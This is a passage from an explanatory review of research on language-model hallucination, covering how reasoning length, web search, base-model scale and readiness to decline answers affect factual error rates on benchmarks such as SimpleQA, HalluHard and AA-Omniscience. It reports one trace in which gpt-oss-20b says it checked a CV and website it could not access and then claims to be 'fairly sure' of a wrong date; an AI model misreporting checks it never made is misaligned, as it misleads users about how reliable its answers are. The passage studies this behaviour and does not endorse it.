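In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in 14 models. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, and all 824 from FRAMES. The FACTS Parametric questions resemble ordinary search queries ("highest hockey stadium in india"). The researchers instructed most of the models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of questions when given this instruction, so the researchers left it out for those two models.

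Accuracy mostly stayed flat as reasoning got longer. The traces of o4-mini grew more than eightfold, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three tests. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, then nothing more at high effort, although their traces more than doubled. The Gemini 2.5 models were the main exception, gaining over 6 points on SimpleQA as the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. However, they had often run out of tokens before finishing at the smaller budgets, and doubling the budget to 2,048 brought no further gain.

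Wrong answers changed much more. On SimpleQA, the hallucination ratio rose by over 15 points for GPT-5 mini, 9 for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

If accuracy stays flat while wrong answers rise by 25 points, abstentions must have fallen by about 25 points. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this by following individual questions. Of the questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong at high but not low effort, it had declined to answer 95.0% at low effort. The reverse happened with Grok-3 mini, where 93.1% of the errors that disappeared at higher effort became abstentions.

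The change in the totals is better evidence than the 95.0% figure that longer reasoning affected the model's decision to answer much more than its ability to answer correctly. In the table above, Qwen3-8B with reasoning on got 3.3% of the questions right and declined 66.7%, so it had few correct answers to lose. If new errors were spread at random across those questions, about 95% of them would come from abstentions.

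The reason some models became bolder is less clear. In one example, gpt-oss-20b considered a few possibilities at low effort and then declined to answer. At high effort, it guessed that someone had received an award from an AI association "maybe in 2005". It then mentioned checking the person's CV and the association's website, neither of which it could access, and wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs.

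They also measured where the wrong answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's traces. On SimpleQA, it appeared on average 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the averages were 68.2% and 26.3%. The wrong answer came earlier only as a share of the trace. In a 300-token trace, 45.7% is token 137, which leaves 163 tokens after it, while in a trace eight times as long, 17.2% is token 413, which leaves almost 2,000. The model could use those extra tokens to argue for a guess. The low- and high-effort averages also cover different questions, since the high-effort errors include many questions that the model had declined at low effort.

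Researchers could test whether the later text causes the overconfidence by stopping a long trace soon after the wrong answer first appears and asking the model to respond. If the model usually declined to answer at that point but answered after the full trace, the extra reasoning would be the cause. Zhao and colleagues describe a pattern in one model's traces but don't run this test.

The instruction to answer only when sure had a larger effect than reasoning length. Qwen3-8B got 30.0% of SimpleQA questions wrong with the instruction and over 90% wrong without it. When Zhao and colleagues retested models without the instruction, longer reasoning still didn't consistently improve accuracy.

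Using extra tokens for separate attempts, rather than for a single long one, reduced errors. A majority vote among 15 attempts lowered the hallucination ratio of GPT-5 mini by 8 points, o3-mini by about 5 and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by over 15. Accuracy again barely changed, except in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gained 4 points on SimpleQA. Most of the eliminated errors became abstentions, probably because wrong guesses differ from one another, whereas abstentions all count as the same answer. For example, "I don't know" can win with six of the 15 votes if the other nine are split among five different years.

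### More reasoning with a search engine

A search engine can supply facts that a model's weights lack. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with and without a search engine on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, where each question gives a chain of clues to an obscure fact. One question asks for the title of a 1980s animated film discussed in a 2023 article, whose author shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal.

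With search, more test-time compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the hallucination ratio from 16.6% to 8.0%. The share of attempted answers that were wrong fell from 29% to 13%. Without search, accuracy did not change with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and hallucinations rose by over 10 percentage points.

The weights were the same in both conditions, so more reasoning doesn't necessarily make this model guess. It seems to do so when the model has no new information to reason about. With search, however, extra compute also allows more searches, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from finding more documents and how much from reasoning more about them.

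### Mathematics and code

Longer reasoning helps more in mathematics, because the question usually contains all the information needed to answer it. Reasoning clearly beats a short answer on long calculations, such as the running totals in Sinha and colleagues' study.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *When More is Less* that accuracy rises with the number of reasoning steps and then falls. They tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, with 60 solutions of varied length for each problem. The best length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. For the smallest model, the best length was greater on problems it found harder.

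Their explanation extends the compounding formula from the section on early mistakes. Each step can go wrong in two ways. The model may choose the wrong thing to work out next, with probability $\sigma$, or choose correctly and work it out wrongly, with probability $E$. After $N$ steps,

$$A(N) = \alpha\,[(1-\sigma)(1-E)]^N$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $\alpha$ is a constant. More steps mean more chances to go wrong, but each step is also easier, so $E$ falls as $N$ rises. The best length balances the two.

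An invented example shows how the balance shifts. The problem has 24 additions, $\sigma$ is 1% and $\alpha$ is 1. The chance of miscalculating a step with $t$ additions is $0.2\% \times t^2$ for a weaker model and a quarter of that for a stronger one.

| Steps | Additions per step | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 50% | 84% |
| 4 | 6 | 71% | 89% |
| 6 | 4 | 77% | 90% |
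| 12 | 2 | 80% | 87% |
| 24 | 1 | 75% | 78% |

The weaker model does best with 12 steps and the stronger one with 6. With 48 additions, both numbers would double. If real models behave like this, a better base model needs less reasoning for the same problem, and a trace length that suits a small model is too long for a large one.

Wu and colleagues' best evidence comes from small models trained only on sums, because they could set the number of steps these models used. On problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Reinforcement learning then moved the model towards 5 steps without any reward for brevity. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on programming problems also shortened its responses as its accuracy rose. But reinforcement learning made DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces longer, so the direction of change may depend on whether a model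 starts below or above its most accurate length.

The evidence from the larger models is weaker. Wu and colleagues report a gap of up to 40 points between the best length and the longest, but choosing the best length after seeing the results exaggerates the gap. Suppose length makes no difference and each of 60 solutions has a 50% chance of being right. If the solutions are divided by length into ten groups of six, the best group will still score about 80% on average. These models also had no reasoning training, and their solutions contain much less checking and backtracking than a reasoning model's trace.

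Other work finds similar curves. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), the best reasoning length for three small Qwen2.5 base models rose steadily from grade-school problems to the hardest MATH problems. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length across ten logic and state-tracking tasks, including tracing what a piece of code does, in models with and without reasoning training. In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026), however, the hardest AIME problems had no clear best length, and longer reasoning could lower accuracy.

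Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, found the same rise and fall in reasoning models when they used budget forcing on three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. They argue that even the initial gain is an illusion, because longer reasoning makes the answers more varied and more of them happen to be right.

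Answers became more varied as the traces grew, but the early gain in accuracy was not merely an illusion. The scores are averages over single answers, so a user who asked once was more likely to get a right one. Variety also can't explain every benefit of reasoning, since Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made some models more reliably right on factual questions. The evidence for the later decline in accuracy is stronger, though repeatedly preventing a model from finishing is an unusual way to make it think. Ghosal and colleagues got up to 22% higher accuracy by spending the same budget on several independent traces and taking a majority vote.

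### Choosing the shortest of several chains

When a model answers the same question many times, its shortest trace is often its best. Hassid and colleagues had four reasoning models answer each of 90 competition mathematics problems 20 times, then compared the shortest response, the longest and a randomly chosen one. They left out responses that never finished.

| Accuracy in mathematics | Random | Shortest | Longest |
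|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 47.7% | 63.4% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.5% | 60.0% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.9% | 71.1% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 78.2% | 83.3% | 58.9% |

The longest reasoning traces did far worse than random ones in every model. Choosing the shortest trace over a random one gave a smaller and less consistent gain, ranging from 2 to 16 points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the shortest trace beat a random one by 1 to 4 points in three models and was very slightly worse in DeepSeek-R1.

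Correct traces also contained fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Sorting by length can't show what caused the errors, but length can help in choosing an answer even if it isn't the cause. Hassid and colleagues propose starting several attempts at once, stopping when the first three finish, and taking a majority vote among them. This beat a vote among all the attempts at every compute budget and was up to 33% faster.

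They also tried to change trace length through training, by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on the shortest, longest or random traces for the same 1,000 questions. The models scored 57.9%, 56.0% and 56.3% in mathematics, respectively. These differences are small, but training on the shortest traces shortened the model's own traces by only about 6% compared with training on random ones.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, found that length matters mainly for problems a model solves some of the time. They sampled answers from three Qwen3 models and compared each trace's length with the average length of correct answers to the same problem, to control for problem difficulty. For problems that a model solved in 25 to 75% of attempts, accuracy peaked near or slightly below that average. Length made little difference for easier and harder problems, partly because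 accuracy has little room to vary when a model nearly always solves or fails a problem.

He and colleagues found that rewarding length directly had side effects. When they rewarded short traces, Qwen3-4B's traces shrank at first but later grew again, mostly in wrong answers. Rewarding long traces lengthened them, but the extra text became increasingly repetitive later in training. A reward that adapts to each problem worked better. During training, it favours either the shorter or the longer half of the model's responses, whichever is more accurate. This raised accuracy on a 2026 mathematics competition by up to 4 points over ordinary reinforcement learning, and Qwen3-4B used 37% fewer tokens on average than before the training.

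The best length also differs between tasks that don't involve calculation. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models can keep track of what the people in a story believe. As o3's reasoning effort rose, its score dropped substantially on the more complex stories and less on the simpler ones. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model did best with a limit of 2,000 tokens on one benchmark and 1,000 on another.

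The table groups the results by task type. A dash means the table has no result for that comparison from the work named in that row.

| Task | Reasoning on against off | More reasoning against less | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts, no search | More right answers in four of six models, fewer wrong ones in four of six | Accuracy mostly flat, wrong answers up in several models and down in two | Zhao and colleagues |
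| Several facts combined, no search | More right answers in all six models | Small gains at first in some models, then flat | Zhao and colleagues |
| Obscure facts, with search | — | More right answers and fewer wrong ones in GPT-5 mini | Zhao and colleagues |
| Situations described in the prompt | Fewer errors about what is there, more about what happens next | — | *HalluWorld* |
| Long running totals | Large gain in Qwen3 models | — | Sinha and colleagues |
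| Mathematics, length forced with "Wait" | — | Accuracy rises, then falls | Ghosal and colleagues |
| Competition mathematics, samples sorted by length | — | Longest traces least accurate, though length may not be the cause | Hassid and colleagues |
| Logic and code tracing | — | Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length | *Critical Thinking* |
| Beliefs of people in a story | — | o3 less accurate, especially on complex stories | *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* |
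| Counting with distractors | Long reasoning lowers accuracy in Claude Opus 4, a short trace helps two Qwen models on some prompts | Depends on the model and the distractor | Gema and colleagues |

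## Whether a more accurate base model makes a more reliable reasoning model

The comparisons in the last section kept the model fixed and changed how long it reasoned. A developer can also pretrain a larger base model on more text, hoping that the reasoning model built on it will make fewer mistakes. If reasoning can't add to what the base model knows, improving the base model should be the main way to get more facts right.

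### GPT-4.5 as a foundation for reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest chat model at the time, and it answers without a reasoning trace. In *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI described more pretraining and training to reason as two complementary ways to improve a model. It predicted that models with more knowledge from pretraining would be "an even stronger foundation for reasoning and tool-using agents". In the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, OpenAI also credits more pretraining with lower hallucination rates.

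OpenAI's evidence on facts was a comparison on SimpleQA. The last two columns below are simple arithmetic.

| SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | No answer | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 37.1% | 0.4% | 37% |
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 15% | 80.3% | 4.7% | 84% |

GPT-4.5 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than either reasoning model. But on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, o3-mini at high effort scored 87.3% and GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%. Reasoning training evidently made o3-mini very good at competition problems without giving it much factual knowledge.

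These figures suggest that more pretraining gives a model more facts. They don't test OpenAI's prediction, because they compare GPT-4.5 with reasoning models that weren't built from it.

On PersonQA, GPT-4.5 was far more accurate than o1 but hallucinated almost as often. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports an accuracy of 78% and a hallucination rate of 0.19 for GPT-4.5, compared with 55% and 0.20 for o1. If the rate is a share of all questions, GPT-4.5 declined only 3% of them and o1 declined 25%.

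### Long answers with citations

SimpleQA and PersonQA test short answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests longer ones, using 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested model was prompted to cite a source for every factual claim.

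For the three subjects other than programming, a judging system took up to five claims from each response, searched for the cited sources and read them in full, including PDFs. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For example, a claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge would count even if it cited the SimpleQA paper correctly, because the paper says the benchmark's answers shouldn't change over time. For programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions, and marked the whole response as a hallucination if it found one.

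The rates are high partly because the test is strict. A true claim fails if the model attributes it to the wrong source. The rates also count only the claims a model makes, so they are closer to error rates among attempts than to hallucination ratios.

Without web search, larger models did better. The average rate was 85.1% for GPT-5 nano, 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. In Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, it was 79.5% for Haiku, 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus, the most capable of the three. These models probably differ in training data and post-training as well as in size, and their developers don't publish enough to separate the effects.

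Three models were tested with and without reasoning, which allows a rough comparison between the effect of a better model and the effect of reasoning.

| Average hallucination rate, no search | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8% | 76.8% |

Going from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 lowered the rate by 13 points with reasoning off and 11 with it on. Turning on reasoning lowered it by 7 points in GPT-5 and 5 in GPT-5.2, but did not meaningfully lower it in DeepSeek-V3.2. The model that was more reliable without reasoning was also more reliable with it, as OpenAI's prediction implies.

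However, three models is a very small sample, and a model with reasoning turned off is not the base model, so GPT-5.2 may owe some of its advantage to better post-training. The GPT-5 comparison may also involve two different sets of weights, since OpenAI's system card lists the fast and thinking versions as separate models.

Fan and colleagues tested different effort levels on the legal questions. Their results are a reason to doubt that the accuracy of direct answers alone determines how reliable a reasoning model is.

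| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | — |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 was about as unreliable as Opus 4.5 at any effort level. Even a little reasoning removed more than a third of GPT-5.2's errors, while more effort barely helped Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 also made more claims when it reasoned, so it didn't lower its error rate by saying less. The rise between low and medium effort may be partly noise, because claims from the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together.

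The open reasoning models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7 had average rates of 80.1% and 77.1%. Both were far less reliable with reasoning than GPT-5.2 was without it. Reasoning training evidently doesn't make up for their other differences from GPT-5.2.

### When the facts come from outside the model

The advantage of a larger model should shrink when the model doesn't have to remember the facts. In HalluHard, web search lowered Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%. That 29.8-point drop is larger than the 19.5-point gap between Haiku and Opus without search. Search also lowered the rate of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. Zhao and colleagues found that more reasoning reduced GPT-5 mini's errors only when the model could search.

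Search prevented invented sources much better than invented details. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning cited a wrong or nonexistent source in 28.1% of its claims without search and 6.4% with it. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 73.8% to 51.6% with search. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A model could therefore find the right paper and still have to describe it without reading it.

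Errors also carried over between turns. On the legal questions, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found. On the programming questions, the rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower than the first.

A prompt can also supply all the facts, as in *HalluWorld*. On its hardest subset, o3 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 15.5%, followed by o3-mini at 17.0%. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of 17.1% and 17.8% with reasoning on. Turning reasoning off raised the rate from 17.8% to 19.5% for Opus 4.6 and from 17.9% to 20.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

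o3-mini did well here despite answering only 15% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so its lack of stored facts did little harm. The gaps between these models are small, and the subset contains only settings that were difficult for at least five models, so the models' exact ranking is not very informative. But o3-mini's good result would be very surprising if hallucination depended only on stored knowledge.

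### Knowledge and the readiness to decline

To see how far a better base model reduces hallucination, we need to measure a model's factual recall separately from how it responds when it can't recall the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, lets us do this. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including business, law, health and software.

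A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. Using $P$ for the number of partly correct answers and the same letters as before for the rest, the test's two main measures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{C+W+P+A} \qquad \text{AA hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{W+P+A}$$

Like the rate in *MedMemoryBench*, this rate excludes correct answers from the denominator. A model that answers every question scores 100%, whether it gets 10% or 99% of them right, and one that declines every question scores 0%.

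*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. This means that the model failed to answer 46% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40% of the whole test. The paper incorrectly describes the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, which would make the two figures add up to 142%.

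The same arithmetic applies to any model:

$$\text{hallucination ratio} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{AA hallucination rate}$$

A developer can therefore reduce the share of wrong answers by giving the model more knowledge, which lowers the first factor, or by getting it to decline more often, which lowers the second.

In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, GPT-4.5 gave wrong answers to 37.1% of all questions and failed to answer 37.5% correctly, so it answered wrongly on 99% of the questions it didn't get right. That rate was 100% for GPT-4o and 83% for the reasoning model o1, which declined more often when it couldn't answer correctly. GPT-4.5 hallucinated much less than GPT-4o because it could answer more questions correctly, and it was hardly any more likely to decline the ones it couldn't.

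The table below applies the formula to newer models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the test's net score adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores abstentions. The share of wrong answers is therefore the accuracy minus the net score. Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions and omits those that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones.

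| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | AA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original test** | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 41% | 5% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| **Version 1.1** | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

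Many of these values are calculated from rounded scores and could be off by a point or more.

In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro as 56% and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro as 55%, but the newer model gave only about half as many wrong answers. A more knowledgeable base should have raised accuracy, so the most likely explanation is that Google changed how readily the model declines to answer. Alternatively, the base may have improved, but extra caution may have made the model lose as many right answers as it gained.

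If Gemini 3 Pro had abstained at random until its wrong answers fell by 19 points, its right answers would also have fallen by about 25 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced wrong answers by the same amount but lost almost no right ones, so its abstentions must depend to some extent on how likely its answers are to be wrong.

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis's April 2026 listing, at 57%, but its net score was only 20, against 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* also reports that GPT-5.5 had more knowledge than its competitors but less often responded that it did not know an answer.

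The difference is larger among current models. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54. Carbon gave about 9 points fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 and about 17 points fewer wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice when the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one. At its current rate of guessing, Fable 5.1 would have to answer about 93% of the questions correctly to give as few wrong answers as Carbon.

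Claude Opus 5.5 had the second-highest net score, 48. Its accuracy was at most 66%, so it answered at most about 18% of the questions incorrectly.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Artificial Analysis doesn't list Argon among the three models with the best net scores, which implies that Argon answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. This doesn't show that Argon has less knowledge than Fable 5.1, because accuracy understates the knowledge of a model that declines some questions it would have got right.

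A model can have a low hallucination rate without any knowledge if it declines to answer. In early September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a non-reasoning model with about a billion parameters. When Jackson and colleagues published the test in 2025, only three models had a net score above zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero and beaten all the others.

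### What base knowledge explains

The base model's knowledge is the more plausible explanation for differences in accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy at the test's launch because of its size and pretraining compute, citing Elon Musk's statement that it has 3 trillion parameters. Greater knowledge did not always come with greater caution in the same results. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, but the Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates.

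Reasoning also improves accuracy by helping a model recall facts it has stored. But once a model is reasoning at length, more effort makes little difference. Claude Fable 5.1 gained only one point of accuracy between its two highest effort settings on each version of the test. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, had a September net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next higher setting.

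At least among leading models, differences in the number of wrong answers depend more on how readily a model declines to answer than on its accuracy. In the table, their accuracy ranges from somewhat over half to about two thirds, but their AA hallucination rates range from 11% to 88%. Suppose a model gets half the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 90%, so it answers 45% of the questions wrongly. Raising its accuracy to 60% would reduce that share to 36%. Lowering its hallucination rate to 50% instead would reduce it to 25%, without adding to the model's knowledge.

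GPT-6 Astra improved in this second way. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate at maximum effort was 51%, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. If both models answered 60% of questions correctly, wrong answers would have fallen from 37% of all questions to 20%. Both are reasoning models, so this is further evidence that reasoning training doesn't determine how often a model guesses.

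OpenAI's scores for Astra are less useful for this purpose. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the announcement gives the highest score the model reached at any effort level, so a user who runs the model at one setting may not get all of those results. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, also told Fortune that Astra's system card doesn't always properly explain its evaluations, which include an internal hallucination benchmark. Without the number of abstentions and the effort level, readers can't tell whether a model with a lower hallucination score knows more or declines to answer more often.

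### Facts that a model half knows

A model's readiness to decline depends partly on its knowledge, because it has to detect that it lacks a fact before it can decline. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions, separate from the HalluHard conversations. Some were about artworks and research papers that didn't exist. Others had the same wording but were about real, obscure ones, such as art shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations.

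The models were more likely to decline questions about invented works than about obscure ones, which they more often answered with hallucinations. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title has no consistent trace in the training text, so the model can detect that it has no information about the work. An obscure paper may leave enough of a trace for the model to recognise the title, but not enough for it to recall the findings. The model may then guess, because a guess has some chance of being right.

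If this explanation is correct, a larger base model will learn some facts properly but only partly remember others that a smaller model wouldn't recognise at all. It could then be more accurate overall but guess at questions the smaller model would decline. This is still a prediction, because the experiment compared types of question, not base models of different sizes.

It also means tests with invented items can make a model look more cautious than it is. Shi and colleagues' unanswerable factual questions have the same weakness.

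Reasoning had opposite effects on abstention in the two model families that Fan and colleagues compared. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 declined to answer significantly more often, especially on questions about obscure works, while the DeepSeek models tended to decline less often. Fan and colleagues think that effective reasoning makes a model more aware of the limits of its knowledge. It is equally plausible that OpenAI rewarded abstention during reasoning training and DeepSeek didn't, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.
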